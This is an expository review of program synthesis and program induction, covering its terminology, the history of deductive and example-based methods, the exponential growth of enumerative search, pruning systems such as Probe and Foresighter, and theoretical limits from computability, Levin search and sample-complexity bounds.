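# Program synthesis and program induction: what they have achieved and why they struggle to scale

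## What program synthesis and program induction are

Program synthesis is the automatic construction of a program that meets a specification of what it must do. Program induction is synthesis from examples of the program's behaviour, such as inputs paired with the outputs they should produce. Researchers in programming languages, logic and machine learning have all worked on the problem, but they use its vocabulary differently. According to the survey *Program Synthesis* (Gulwani, Polozov and Singh, 2017), computer scientists have regarded program synthesis as a holy grail since the 1950s. Many people have used a synthesizer without knowing it through FlashFill, a feature of Microsoft Excel that works out a text transformation from a few examples the user types.

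### One small task, specified three ways

Suppose a spreadsheet has a column of names, and each name like "John Smith" must become "Smith, J." A language for such jobs needs very few operations. `Word(x, k)` picks the k-th word of the string x, `First(s)` takes the first character of s, and `Concat(s, t)` joins two strings. The programmer may also write constant strings. Researchers call a small language of this sort, designed for one kind of task, a domain-specific language (DSL). In this one the whole program fits on a line:

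`Concat(Word(x, 2), Concat(", ", Concat(First(Word(x, 1)), ".")))`

A computer stores the line as a syntax tree. Each operation is a node with its arguments below it. The outermost `Concat` is the root, and the variable x, the numbers and the constant strings are the leaves. This tree has twelve nodes, six of which are operations. Either count can serve as the program's size, so one paper can report size 6 and another size 12 for the same program.

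A formula is the strictest way to specify the task. Writing + for joining strings and f₁ for the first letter of f, it could run:

for all non-empty words f and l, P(f + " " + l) = l + ", " + f₁ + "."

A machine can check any candidate program P against this formula. But the formula covers only names of exactly two words, so a program that crashes on "Plato" or "Mary Ann Jones" can still satisfy it. The formula is also so close to the program that writing it takes most of the work of writing the program.

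Examples are much easier to supply. The single pair "John Smith" → "Smith, J." is a very loose specification, because even a program that always prints "Smith, J." satisfies it. Gulwani and colleagues say that possibly millions of programs in FlashFill's language fit this pair. There are so many partly because the nine-character output can be cut into consecutive pieces in 2⁸ = 256 ways. A program can also write each piece as a constant or, if the piece occurs in the input, copy it from there, and it can find the place to copy from by counting from the left, from the right or from the space. A second pair, "Ada Lovelace" → "Lovelace, A.", rules out the constant program but doesn't settle whether the surname is the second word or the last one. A third pair, such as "Mary Ann Jones" → "Jones, M.", settles that.

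The same request in words might be "put the surname first, then a comma and the initial". A colleague would need no further explanation, although the sentence omits the full stop and assumes the reader knows which part of "Gabriel García Márquez" is the surname. Solar-Lezama (2018) points out in *Introduction to Program Synthesis*, a set of MIT course notes with later additions, that synthesizers could do little with descriptions like this before language models.

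### The three choices that define a synthesizer

Gulwani and colleagues characterise a synthesizer by how its user expresses intent, which programs it searches, and how it searches them.

Besides formulas, examples and words, a user can express intent with a trace, a step-by-step record of how the program should treat one input. Solar-Lezama notes that the literature separates programming by example, where the user gives only inputs and outputs, from programming by demonstration, where the user also gives traces. For the factorial function, an example would give the input 4 and the output 24, and a demonstration would also show the multiplication 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. Traces carry more information but take more effort to produce. A programmer can also write part of the program and leave holes for the synthesizer to fill.

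The specification can also be a complete program. The existing program defines the required behaviour, and the synthesizer looks for a better way to write it. This is the natural choice for someone who wants a faster equivalent of slow code (researchers call this superoptimization) or a readable version of code that was deliberately scrambled.

The second choice is the search space, the set of candidate programs that the synthesizer may return. It has to be large enough to contain a program that does the job and small enough to search. The DSL for names has no operation that capitalizes a letter, so no search within it can find a program that does so. Designers restrict a space by limiting the operations or the control structure. They may allow only straight-line code, for instance, or only loops that follow a template. Many newer systems accept a grammar from the user along with the specification.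 The grammar narrows the search and makes the resulting programs easier to read, because they have a form the user chose.

Solar-Lezama includes this control over the search space in the definition of program synthesis, which is producing code from requirements on both its behaviour and its form. The definition helps to separate synthesis from three neighbouring fields. A compiler also turns a high-level description into running code, but it applies fixed transformation rules on a fixed schedule, whereas a synthesizer has to discover how to perform the task. This distinction is less clear for some research compilers, which search for the best sequence of transformations. Logic programming systems accept requirements in logical form and then run the same generic search for every input, so they never produce a specialised program and can be much slower than one. Machine learning fits a function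 to data, usually from a tightly prescribed class such as linear classifiers or decision trees, while synthesis researchers want methods that work for more general classes of programs, especially those with loops or recursion. Solar-Lezama is willing to count machine learning as a special case of synthesis in which the specification is a dataset.

The third choice is the search technique. An enumerative synthesizer checks candidate programs one by one against the specification. A deductive synthesizer derives the program from the specification using rules of inference. Others translate the problem into a logical formula and pass it to a constraint solver, which looks for values that make the formula true. Statistical techniques use random sampling or a trained model to guide the search. Many systems combine these techniques. For a general-purpose programming language and an arbitrary specification,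 the synthesis problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve every instance. Almost every successful synthesizer therefore searches a space that somebody has narrowed beforehand.

### Two meanings of "induction"

An online exchange in 2026 shows how much confusion the terms can cause. Furman (2026), in *Deep Learning as Program Synthesis*, argued that training a neural network amounts to a search for simple programs that explain the data. James Koppel, who studied for a doctorate in MIT's Computer-Aided Programming Group, commented that "program induction" would have been the better keyword. (Koppel posts as Darmani, whose Hacker News profile links to Koppel's personal website and lists a doctorate in programming languages from MIT.)

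According to Koppel, "program synthesis" is a term from programming-languages and formal-methods research that usually refers to practical techniques for generating programs from specifications, examples, human feedback or existing code. "Program induction" is a machine-learning term for the idea that supervised learning consists of learning programs. Furman had chosen "synthesis" on purpose, because "induction" suggested predicting a sequence to him and he expected training to construct a program bit by bit, without enumerating candidates. Koppel replied that brute-force enumeration is a perfectly good synthesis technique, and the first one that Solar-Lezama's course teaches. Koppel is clearly right about usage, since Gulwani and colleagues also list enumeration among the field's main techniques, but that doesn't settle whether Furman is right about neural networks.

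Machine-learning researchers also disagree among themselves about what "induction" means. In *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis*, Chaudhuri (2025) describes the aim as learning functions from data and representing them as programs, which are induced by combining symbolic search with gradient-based optimization. People can inspect the resulting program, though some of its components may be neural networks. In *Recent Advances in Neural Program Synthesis*, Kant (2018) uses "induction" for nearly the opposite. Kant describes two black boxes that each take a set of constraints, such as input-output pairs, and then produce outputs for new inputs. Kant calls it synthesis when the box also displays the program it uses, and induction when the box only mimics the program and keeps its workings hidden.

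In Kant's illustration, Alice shows Bob the pairs (3, 9), (5, 25) and (9, 81), then asks for the value at 10. Bob answers 100. Alice can also try 24, −6, π or some enormous number, and each correct answer raises her confidence, but no finite list of answers can establish that Bob is squaring the input rather than computing a close approximation. If Bob instead says that the function is x², she can stop asking. His formula could still be wrong, but Alice would see the mistake at once, without having to find an input that exposes it.

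Kant classifies systems by their output, while the older distinction concerns their input. The clearest usage keeps these distinctions separate. It reserves "program induction" for program synthesis from examples, which Solar-Lezama calls inductive synthesis, and uses "neural program induction" for a network that imitates a program without writing one out.

### From proofs to search

The ambition to automate programming is as old as the stored-program computer. In a 1945 plan for one of the first such machines, quoted by Solar-Lezama, Alan Turing predicted that programming need never become drudgery, because any part of it that was "quite mechanical" could be handed to the machine itself. Gulwani and colleagues trace one idea behind synthesis back further, to work in constructive mathematics from 1932 on that combined solutions to smaller problems to build algorithms and proofs of their correctness.

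That idea became a research programme once automated theorem provers existed. Cordell Green framed synthesis as theorem proving in 1969, and Zohar Manna and Richard Waldinger developed a full framework for it over the 1970s and 1980s. The specification in this approach, deductive synthesis, is a logical statement of the form

∀x ∃z R(x, z)

which reads: for every input x there is an output z that stands in the relation R to x. The synthesizer looks for a constructive proof, one that shows how to obtain z from x. Such a proof contains a method, and the synthesizer extracts the method as a program.

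Arnania, Kobaladze and Sanikidze (2025), in *From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation*, a bachelor's thesis that reviews the field, derive a small program from a proof. The function takes a number n and a list, and it must return "true" exactly when n is less than or equal to every element. The proof is by induction on the list. For the empty list the condition holds trivially, so the output is "true". Any other list has a first element h and a remainder t, and n is at most every element exactly when n ≤ h and n is at most everything in t. If n ≤ h, the answer is whatever the function returns for t. If not, the answer is "false". The proof translates directly into a program, with the induction becoming a recursive call on t and the case split becoming an if-statement. The program doesn't need testing, because the proof guarantees that it meets the specification.

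This is an attractive way to get software, but it lost ground, partly because proofs are hard to find. The tree of possible inferences grows exponentially, and Gulwani and colleagues note that a theorem-proving loop is not guaranteed to be efficient or even to finish.

The specification was arguably the worse problem. Deductive synthesis needs a complete one, and in many cases writing it proved as complicated as writing the program. Specifications are also easy to get wrong. For example, a program that returns an empty list for every input satisfies "the output is in ascending order", so a specification for sorting must also require the output to contain the same elements as the input. This corrected specification is still shorter than most sorting programs, but payroll software has no such compact description because its rules are mostly special cases. Gulwani and colleagues expect that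 a full description of many real applications would be about as large as the program itself. They add that users often don't know everything they want until they start working with a programmer or a tool.

The deductive approach survived in systems that relied on a person's guidance. In KIDS, which Douglas Smith built at the Kestrel Institute, the user started from a formal definition and refined it step by step by choosing strategies such as divide and conquer. Arnania and colleagues report that KIDS handled real problems in transportation scheduling. Proof assistants such as Coq can still extract programs from proofs, but a human directs the proof.

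Other researchers had meanwhile turned from complete specifications to examples. David Shaw and colleagues built a framework that learned restricted programs in the language Lisp from a single input-output pair. Phillip Summers and Alan Biermann extended the approach to a richer class of Lisp programs, using several pairs. Pygmalion, an early system for programming by demonstration, inferred recursive programs from concrete executions. With examples, users no longer had to write a complete specification, but examples can be ambiguous, as the "John Smith" task illustrates.

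The field revived in the two decades before 2017, partly because faster computers and much better constraint solvers let synthesizers explore larger spaces of programs in reasonable time. New techniques also helped. The Sketch system let programmers write a partial program and have a solver fill in the missing parts. New methods of enumeration and random search made synthesis work in domains that researchers had found hard to capture in theorems and rewrite rules. Solar-Lezama's list of successes from before language models includes Strassen's method for multiplying matrices and provably correct code for inserting an element into a red-black tree, a self-balancing data structure that programmers find hard to implement correctly.

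These algorithms are impressive but short. Solar-Lezama describes the search techniques of that period as limited to "fairly small programs", and Gulwani and colleagues judged in 2017 that synthesis was still rarely applicable to industrial-size projects. Language models now write far larger programs, usually without any proof that the code is right. The questions now are how large a program each method can find, what stops it from finding larger ones, and how much of that obstacle language models have removed. People who want to explain neural networks ask these questions because, as Casper (2023) argued in *EIS V: Blind Spots in AI Safety Interpretability Research*, recovering the algorithm inside a trained network requires program synthesis, program induction or translation between programming languages.

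## Enumerating programs and the growth of the search space

The simplest synthesizer goes through every program in its language, shortest first, and runs each one on the examples until one passes. It needs no theory of the task and no training data. If the language contains a program that fits, and every program in it halts, the search eventually finds a shortest one. But the number of programs grows so fast with length that finding even a moderately long one can take centuries.

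### Counting the candidates

Take a language of arithmetic expressions with four possible leaves (x, y, 0 and 1) and three operators (+, − and ×), each of which takes two arguments. An expression with k operators always has k + 1 leaves. To write one down, a synthesizer has to choose the shape of the tree, an operator for each of the k branching points and a leaf for each of the k + 1 ends. Mathematicians call the number of shapes the k-th Catalan number, which runs 1, 2, 5, 14, 42 as k goes from 1 to 5. The number of programs is therefore

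Catalan(k) × 3ᵏ × 4ᵏ⁺¹

With one operator, this is 1 × 3 × 16 = 48. The last column below assumes a computer that checks a billion programs a second.

| Operators | Tree nodes | Programs | Time to check them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 48 | under a microsecond |
| 3 | 7 | 34,560 | 35 microseconds |
| 5 | 11 | 41,803,776 | 0.04 seconds |
| 8 | 17 | 2.5 × 10¹² | 41 minutes |
| 10 | 21 | 4.2 × 10¹⁵ | 48 days |
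| 12 | 25 | 7.4 × 10¹⁸ | 235 years |

Each extra operator adds one more operator to choose and one more leaf, which multiplies the number of programs by 3 × 4 = 12. It also multiplies the number of tree shapes by a factor that approaches 4, so each extra operator eventually multiplies the total by about 48. Two more operators multiply it by roughly 2,300, so a computer a thousand times faster can handle fewer than two more operators in the same time. Even a program with ten operators is small, since the one that turns "John Smith" into "Smith, J." already has six.

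The factor of 48 depends on the language. Doubling the vocabulary to six operators and eight leaves raises it to 192, which is why designers keep their languages small. A small language also contains fewer wrong programs that happen to fit the user's examples. Solar-Lezama describes a small language for lists, with sorting, slicing, joining and recursion. A user who wants to reverse lists supplies one example, with the numbers 1 to 8 as input and the same numbers backwards as output. Infinitely many Python programs would fit that example, but in the small language the shortest program that fits is the correct one.

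Gulwani and colleagues describe the size of the program space and the difficulty of working out what the user wants as the two inherent challenges of the field. The general problem is undecidable, but exhaustive search can be impractical even without undecidability. The arithmetic language has no loops and every program in it halts, yet checking all the programs with twelve operators would take two centuries.

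Gulwani and colleagues use the size of the search space to show how far synthesis was from industrial code in 2017. Phothilimthana, Thakur and colleagues had designed LENS, the best superoptimizer of the time, to handle longer pieces of code by discarding invalid candidates quickly (*Scaling up Superoptimization*, 2016). LENS could explore a space of 10⁷⁹ programs, but finding an expert's implementation of MD5, a standard function that computes a short fingerprint of a file, would mean exploring a space of 10⁵⁹⁴³.

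Common estimates put the number of atoms in the observable universe near 10⁸⁰, so LENS clearly did not visit its candidates one by one. The gap between the two search spaces is less extreme when measured in program length, because the exponent in the number of programs grows roughly in proportion to length. If both spaces used the same instructions, the MD5 program would be about 75 times as long as the longest program LENS could handle (5943 ÷ 79). That is still a large gap for a method whose search space multiplies with every added instruction, even though a programmer can write MD5 on a page or two.

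### Building programs from the root or from the leaves

An enumerative synthesizer can build syntax trees from the root down or from the leaves up. A top-down search begins with a single hole, □, which stands for the whole program. It keeps a list of unfinished programs, takes the first, fills a hole in every way the grammar allows and adds the results to the list.

Gulwani and colleagues work through a search for a function f with f(0, 1) = 1 and f(1, 2) = 3, in a language of sums and conditionals over x and y. The search starts with a hole, □, which marks a missing expression, and expands it into x, y, □ + □ and an if-expression with three holes. The program x fails on the first example, and y fails on the second. The search then expands □ + □ into x + □, y + □ and some larger forms, and expands x + □ into x + x, x + y and so on. The program x + x fails, but x + y passes both examples.

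A bottom-up search starts with the leaves and keeps a bank of complete expressions. In each round, it applies every operator to expressions from the bank and adds the results. The synthesizer can run these expressions because they are complete, which allows a powerful form of pruning. It discards any new expression that gives the same outputs as one already in the bank on all the example inputs. Researchers call two such expressions observationally equivalent.

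In the arithmetic language, suppose the specification has one example, with x = 2 and y = 3, so that the four leaves have the values 2, 3, 0 and 1. Of the 48 expressions with one operator, the bank keeps only seven, because the other 41 repeat a value it already holds. For example, x + 0 gives 2, just as x does, and x × x gives 4, just as x + x does. A second example, with x = 5 and y = 1, gives x + x and x × x the different values 10 and 25, so the bank has to keep both, and the number of expressions kept rises to 18. Further examples cannot raise it again, because one operator can produce only 18 functions that the leaves don't already provide.

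The test takes little computation because it doesn't need to establish whether two expressions are truly equivalent, which can be very hard. Solar-Lezama points out that it also works when the synthesizer has no access to the source code of its building blocks. A synthesizer that can only run `sort` will still discard `sort(sort(in))` once its output matches that of `sort(in)`. Each discarded expression saves an exponential amount of work, since the search never builds the larger programs that would have contained it. In the arithmetic language, the round for two operators combines the leaves with 18 expressions rather than 48. This reduces the number of candidates from 1,152 to 432, which represent only 77 new functions.

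Top-down search cannot take full advantage of this, because an unfinished program such as x + □ has no output to compare. It needs other ways to avoid duplicates, such as a well-designed grammar. Solar-Lezama gives the example of w×5 + x×2 + y×3 + z×2. A grammar that lets any two sums be added can produce this sum as 120 different trees, because there are 5 ways to place the brackets and 24 ways to order the terms. A grammar that allows only a single term to the left of each plus sign fixes the brackets, which reduces the number of trees to 24.

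Observational equivalence also requires that two expressions that agree on the examples stay interchangeable inside any larger program. Arithmetic meets this condition, but code that changes its variables does not. When x is 3, both (x + 2)/5 and x − 2 equal 1. If the line "x = x + 5" runs first, they equal 2 and 6, so a synthesizer that discarded one of them could lose the program it needed. Recursion causes similar trouble, since the value of a recursive call depends on the rest of the program, which the search has not built yet. One remedy is to require an example for every recursive call, so a user who wants to reverse [1, 2, 3] must also supply the answer for [2, 3]. Solar-Lezama concedes that this may ask too much of a user, but it suits reverse engineering, where extra examples are often easy to obtain.

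### Why the growth survives pruning

Even if a synthesizer had a perfect test for duplicates and kept only one expression for each function, its search space could still grow exponentially. In the arithmetic language, an expression can start from 1 and grow in rounds, each of which multiplies by x and then adds or subtracts either 1 or y. Each round uses two operators and offers four options, and every sequence of choices gives a different polynomial. Ten operators therefore yield at least 4⁵ = 1,024 different functions, and this lower bound quadruples with every two additional operators.

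Pruning slows this growth. If a synthesizer can test N candidates and each operator multiplies the number of candidates by g, it can search programs of up to about log N / log g operators. For a trillion candidates, lowering g from 48 to 5 would raise that limit from about 7 operators to about 17, but each additional operator would still multiply the number of candidates by five.

Pruning does cap the size of the bank in one case. If programs return only true or false and the specification has n examples, there are 2ⁿ possible patterns of answers, so with ten examples the bank holds at most 1,024 expressions. But ten true-or-false answers provide little information about which program the user wants, and each example added to settle that doubles the cap.

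Bidirectional search also roughly doubles the length of program that can be found, provided that the operations can be run in reverse. It works forwards from the inputs and backwards from the desired outputs until the two searches meet. If every step offers ten options, there are ten billion ten-step programs, but searching five steps from each end produces only 100,000 states per side. Gulwani and colleagues report that researchers have used this method for geometric constructions and superoptimization.

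Another refinement is to enumerate programs before seeing the task. The team Unagi won a program-synthesis contest in 2013 after listing every expression up to size 15 in the contest's language of operations on bits. It ran each expression on 256 fixed inputs and stored the results, so it could then find small programs by looking them up. For programs larger than 50, Unagi split the examples into groups, found a small program for each group and joined these programs with if-conditions. The whole effort took 3,000 hours of rented computing time.

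Solar-Lezama explains the splitting idea with four examples: (4, 5) → 4, (12, 14) → 12, (13, 10) → 10 and (5, 1) → 1. The program "return the first number" is right on the first two, and "return the second number" is right on the other two. The synthesizer then searches for a condition that separates the two groups, such as "the second number is larger than the first". The total work is the sum of three small searches, whereas a single search for the whole program would have to consider combinations of all three parts, so their sizes would multiply. Splitting works only when the task divides into cases that short programs can handle.

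Solar-Lezama says bottom-up search is hard to scale beyond "a handful of terms", even with aggressive pruning. The method is also bad at finding constants, because it has to build any number that the grammar does not supply.

### Probe and the reach of bottom-up search

*Just-in-Time Learning for Bottom-Up Enumerative Synthesis* (Barke, Peleg and Polikarpova, 2020) tested several forms of the method on the same tasks, which made it clearer how many terms count as a handful. One task is to remove all the angle brackets from a string. The language has the input, three constants (the empty string, "<" and ">") and two operations, `concat` and `replace`. It has no loops, and `replace` changes only the first match, so the program has to call it once for every bracket. Three calls (10 nodes in the program's tree) are enough for two of the three examples, but satisfying all three takes six calls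 (19 nodes).

The researchers first searched in order of height, the number of levels in the tree, on the task with two examples. The four leaves combine into 80 expressions of height one, which observational equivalence cuts to 15. The next level has 1,023 expressions, and the one after that has about 30 million. The 10-node solution is on that level, and the search had not found it after 20 minutes. A search in order of size, counted in tree nodes, found it in one second, after at most 2,048 programs. Useful programs tend to be tall and thin, and a search by height spends most of its time on bushy ones. But the search by size also failed to find the 19-node program for the full task in 20 minutes, although that program is among the first four million or so in order of size.

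Barke and colleagues then built Probe, a synthesizer that changes its search order as it runs. Probe gives every symbol in the language a weight and tries programs with the lowest total weight first. All the weights start at 3, so Probe initially searches in order of program size. When it finds a short program that removes one "<" and one ">", which solves one of the three examples, it lowers the weight of that program's symbols to 2 and starts again. Next it finds the 10-node program, which solves two examples, and the weight of the unused `concat` rises to 4. The 19-node program now has a total weight of 38, which puts it among the first 130,000 candidates, and Probe finds it in a total of 23 seconds.

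This depends on choosing the right partial solutions. More than 3,100 programs solve at least one of the first two examples, and many of them contain useless steps, such as adding a "<" and then deleting it. Probe therefore learns only from the most probable program for each subset of examples. When Barke and colleagues let it learn from every partial solution, it did worse than an unguided search.

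The comparison covered 140 tasks: 82 on strings, 27 on bit manipulation and 31 on circuits. The string tasks were deliberately hard ones that an earlier synthesizer had failed to solve. With ten minutes per task on a laptop, Probe solved 91. The paper's introduction compares this with 44 for a baseline bottom-up search, but that baseline enumerates programs in order of height. The paper's results for the separate domains show that plain search in order of size (number of nodes) solved 84. Most of the improvement therefore came from ordering programs by size rather than height, and learning added seven tasks.

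Learning helped much more when the language was larger. For 70 of the string tasks, Barke and colleagues replaced the tailored grammars with one that contained every string operation in the standard format, plus 48 constant strings and 11 constant integers. Probe then solved 25 tasks, the search by size solved 9 and the search by height solved 1. Much of the unguided searches' earlier success had come from people choosing the right operations and constants for each task in advance.

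The solutions are small. In one task, the program must return the date before or after a dash, depending on a number, and the shortest solution has 14 nodes. Probe found a solution in 34 seconds, while none of the other synthesizers that Barke and colleagues tried produced a comparable one within ten minutes. Some of Probe's programs also show the weakness with constants. One builds the number 17, which its grammar apparently lacked, by joining the strings "1" and "9", converting the result to the number 19 and subtracting 2.

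The size of a synthesized program means little until someone tests it on new inputs, because a program can be made arbitrarily long by memorising answers. CVC4, a constraint solver that won the 2019 synthesis competition, solved 107 of the 140 tasks, and one of its solutions has more than 7,100 nodes. Its solutions are on average nine times as large as Probe's. For the string tasks, most of the extra size comes from if-conditions that treat the examples as separate cases. Barke and colleagues had extra examples for nine string tasks, and on these CVC4's programs were right 68% of the time. On two of the tasks, they were right only on the 7 examples out of 100 that CVC4 had been given. Probe solved only five of the nine tasks, but its programs were right on every extra example.

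### Discarding many programs at once

All these searches build a program before they reject it. A synthesizer can do better if it can prove that a whole family of programs must fail. Solar-Lezama illustrates this with queries in SQL, the standard language for databases. Suppose one table lists employees with their departments, another lists departments with their buildings, and the desired output is the names Todd and Sally. The synthesizer can first try queries with a hole in place of the condition, such as "select department from Employee where □". A condition can only remove rows, so filling the hole with "true" gives the largest output the query can have. That output lists departments and doesn't include Todd or Sally, so the synthesizer can reject the query for every possible condition.

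In pruning by abstraction, the synthesizer runs programs on a rough description of the data, which tracks a few facts and ignores the rest. *Presynthesis* (Dong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 4-bit numbers. A program takes a number x and applies two steps, each of which shifts the number left by one or two places or adds 1 or 2, so there are 4 × 4 = 16 programs. One input-output example requires the program to turn 0001 into 0110.

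A description that tracks only the last bit rules out four programs, because their results must end in 1. Tracking the last two bits rules out 14, leaving only "shift by two, then add 2" and "add 2, then shift by one". Both produce 0110, but only the first also satisfies another example, 0010 → 1010.

A more detailed abstraction rules out more programs but makes pruning slower. The synthesizer has to work out every abstract value that some program could reach from the input, including those that cannot lead to the required output. The number of these values rises quickly with the level of detail, so at some point pruning takes more time than it saves.

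Dong and colleagues do this work before any task arrives, in a stage they call presynthesis. Their system, Foresighter, builds one large graph of how each operation changes the abstract values for all the inputs it may later receive. It also records which abstract inputs can lead to each point in the graph. When a task arrives, Foresighter works backwards from the desired output, following only points that the given input can reach.

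They tested Foresighter on 3,817 SQL tasks with 17 examples each and a ten-minute limit. It solved 2,604 of them, 15% more than the best earlier SQL synthesizer, in a median time of 0.01 seconds. The preparation took about 12 hours and filled 68 gigabytes of disk. It covers inputs of at most three tables with 15 columns each.

Presynthesis made the system much faster but helped it solve few additional tasks. Dong and colleagues ran the same system without the twelve hours of advance preparation, so that it did all its pruning during the task. The median time rose from 0.01 to 9.3 seconds, but the system still solved 2,587 tasks, only 17 fewer than with presynthesis.

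They also propose a "scaling law" for search-based synthesis, by analogy with deep learning, where performance keeps improving with larger models, more data and more computing. They hypothesize that finer abstraction will keep making synthesis faster, given enough computing resources. To test this, they ran Foresighter with no abstraction and then with one to four kinds of facts about each table: the number of rows, the number of columns, which columns come from an input table, and the type of each column. With presynthesis, the total time kept falling as more kinds were added, and with all four it was 16% of the time without abstraction. When the system pruned during the task, the time fell at first and then rose.

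This supports the hypothesis over four levels of detail, but the stored graph grew from 4 megabytes with one kind of fact to 51 gigabytes with four. Synthesis with all four ran about six times as fast as with none, and in the arithmetic language a sixfold speed-up would not offset the extra search that one more operator requires. On string tasks, the most detailed description cut the average time from 0.107 to 0.094 seconds, but Foresighter solved 90 of 108 tasks with or without it.

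Foresighter failed 1,213 SQL tasks. It failed 653 of them mainly because its query language lacked a feature they needed, and adding those features would enlarge the search space. On another 543, it pruned the candidate queries but ran out of time while running the rest on the real tables. The correct queries for these 543 tasks typically combined many tables and had complicated conditions.

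## What theory proves about the difficulty of finding programs

Better pruning and search orders let an enumerative synthesizer find somewhat longer programs, but its work still multiplies with every added operation. A cleverer method might avoid this, so theorists have asked how well any method could do. Some of their theorems are about what a computer can decide with unlimited time, and others are about how many examples it needs or how long it has to search. The theorems about search time best explain why synthesis is hard to scale.

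### What no algorithm can decide

Kim (2024), in *Program Synthesis is Σ₃⁰-Complete*, asked how hard it is to tell whether a synthesis task has a solution at all. Kim's programs come from a minimal language with integer variables, arithmetic, if-statements and while-loops, which is enough to express any computation. Written out in full, the question is whether

there is a program P such that, for every input x, there is a finished run of P on x whose result meets the specification.

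Logicians rank problems by how often such a statement switches between "there is" and "for every". Problems in the class Σ⁰₁ need only "there is". The best known is the halting problem, which asks whether a program ever stops on a given input, that is, whether there is a finished run. A computer can confirm a "yes" by running the program until it stops, but no general method can detect every run that never stops. The class Σ⁰₃ allows three alternating steps, "there is, for every, there is", as in the statement above. Kim proved that synthesis is Σ⁰₃-complete, which means it belongs to this class and is as hard as anything in it.

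No computer can be a perfect verifier, one that instantly reports whether a program gives a correct result on every input. Even with such a verifier, a synthesizer could only try programs one after another until one passed, and it would search forever if the task had no solution. Kim concludes that no method can improve on enumeration in terms of what is computable.

The problem becomes easier when there are only finitely many inputs, as in programming by example. With ten inputs, the question is whether some program halts on all ten and meets the specification each time. Kim shows that this version is only Σ⁰₁-complete, like the halting problem. A synthesizer can run all programs in turns, giving each a little more time in every round, and it will eventually find a solution if one exists. A solution always exists when the specification is just a list of outputs and the language is unrestricted,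 because a program can store the list. Removing loops from the language also makes synthesis easier, because every run then finishes. Synthesis for all inputs becomes Σ⁰₂-complete, one step below the general problem.

Many synthesizers try to find a program that is correct on every input by using CEGIS, a loop that proposes a program, looks for an input on which it fails, adds that input to the examples and repeats. Kim gives an example in which this loop never ends. The language can set x to a constant, compare y with a constant and run one statement after another. The task is to copy y into x, which starts at 0. For the inputs 1, 2 and 3, a chain of three statements like "if y is 1, set x to 1" works. But if C is the largest constant in the chain, the program fails when y is C + 1. CEGIS adds this input and lengthens the chain, but the longer chain fails in the same way.

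No finite program in this language can copy y, but CEGIS fails to detect this. If the language also had the statement "x := y", a version of CEGIS that always proposed the shortest fitting program would soon find it, while a version that preferred chains could still run forever.

These theorems imply that no synthesizer can be guaranteed to solve every task, but they have little bearing on how long it takes to find a short program. Any practical synthesizer limits the size and running time of its candidates. Within such limits, the problem is decidable on a finite set of inputs because the computer can try every candidate on every input, though this could take centuries.

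### Universal search and its price

In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff described an ideal way to learn from data that ignores limits on computing time. Solomonoff induction gives every program a weight of 2⁻ˡ, where l is its length in bits, and discards the programs that contradict the data. It then predicts the next observation by averaging the remaining programs' predictions according to their weights. A 20-bit program counts about a thousand times as much as a 30-bit one, so the method has a strong preference, or prior, for simple explanations. No computer can carry it out exactly, because no algorithm can determine in general whether a program that is still running will eventually reproduce the data.

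In 1973, Leonid Levin published a search method that a computer can actually carry out. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, describes it as running all programs in parallel and devoting a fraction 2⁻ˡ of the time to each program of length l. The computer checks every result and stops at the first correct one. In a simplified variant, program 1 runs on every second step, program 2 on every second step of those left over, and so on, which gives the order 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1, 4. A program that never stops therefore cannot block the others. In synthesis, the check consists of running a candidate on the examples. If a program of length l solves the problem, Levin search needs at most about

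2ˡ × (running time of that program + time to check its result).

For any fixed program, the factor 2ˡ is the same however large the input, so Levin search is at most a constant factor slower than the best algorithm for a problem, and nobody needs to know that algorithm beforehand. But the constant is enormous. Trevisan (2010), in *The Program-Enumeration Bottleneck in Average-Case Complexity Theory*, points out that Levin search may be extremely slow on problems that a ten-byte program solves quickly. Ten bytes are 80 bits, and 2⁸⁰ is about 1.2 × 10²⁴. At a billion steps a second, the search could take 38 million years to find a ten-byte program that runs in a single step.

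Hutter constructed an algorithm that replaces the large factor with a large additive constant. It takes at most about five times as long as any program that can be proved correct and fast, plus a constant that grows exponentially with the length of the proof.

Trevisan gives a reason to think some such slowdown is unavoidable. If the slowdown of a universal search grew only polynomially with program length l (as l² or l³, for example), P would equal NP. Computers could then efficiently solve every problem whose solutions they can efficiently check, which most computer scientists doubt. The proof starts with a logical formula that is true under some assignment of true and false to its variables. A program that stores this assignment as a constant and prints it is about as long as the formula and runs almost immediately, so a universal search with a polynomial slowdown would find the assignment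 in polynomial time. An efficient method for finding such assignments would also give efficient methods for every other problem in NP.

Trevisan's argument applies to searches that must do well on every program. A search can still be fast on the programs someone cares about if it gives them more of its time. However the search divides its time, a program that gets a fraction q of it takes 1/q times as long to finish as it would alone. In *Towards Practical Universal Search*, Schaul and Schmidhuber assigned short codes to a few powerful instructions suited to the domain, which greatly reduced the slowdown. If a routine takes 300 bits to write in a general language, giving it a 5-bit code reduces the slowdown by a factor of 2²⁹⁵. Domain-specific languages owe much of their success to the same effect. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) extends the idea by studying what happens to Levin's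 guarantee when a language model replaces the universal computer.

### Enough data, too many programs

Levin search can be slow even when the examples leave no doubt about what the program should do. A standard calculation shows how few examples this takes. Suppose that someone draws examples at random and that a certain program is wrong on more than a fraction ε of all inputs, weighted by how often they occur. The chance that it passes one example is below 1 − ε, and the chance that it passes m examples is below (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm). There are 2ᴸ programs of L bits, so the chance that any bad one among them passes is below 2ᴸ × e^(−εm). This is at most δ if

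m ≥ (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

With this many examples, any L-bit program that fits them all has an error of at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. For a program of 10,000 bits, or 1,250 bytes, with ε and δ both at 0.01, the formula gives about 694,000 examples. A spreadsheet user is unlikely to supply that many, but a computer that can query an existing program could collect them in seconds. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹⁰, candidate programs of this length. Doubling the length to 20,000 bits doubles the number of examples but squares the number of candidates.

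The guarantee holds only if the new inputs come from the same source as the examples, and a program with an error of 1% may still be wrong on every input of some rare but important kind. The guarantee also does not cover memorising, because a program that stores the answers to m examples is usually more than m bits long, so m examples are too few for the formula to apply. CVC4's solution with over 7,100 nodes was a program of this kind.

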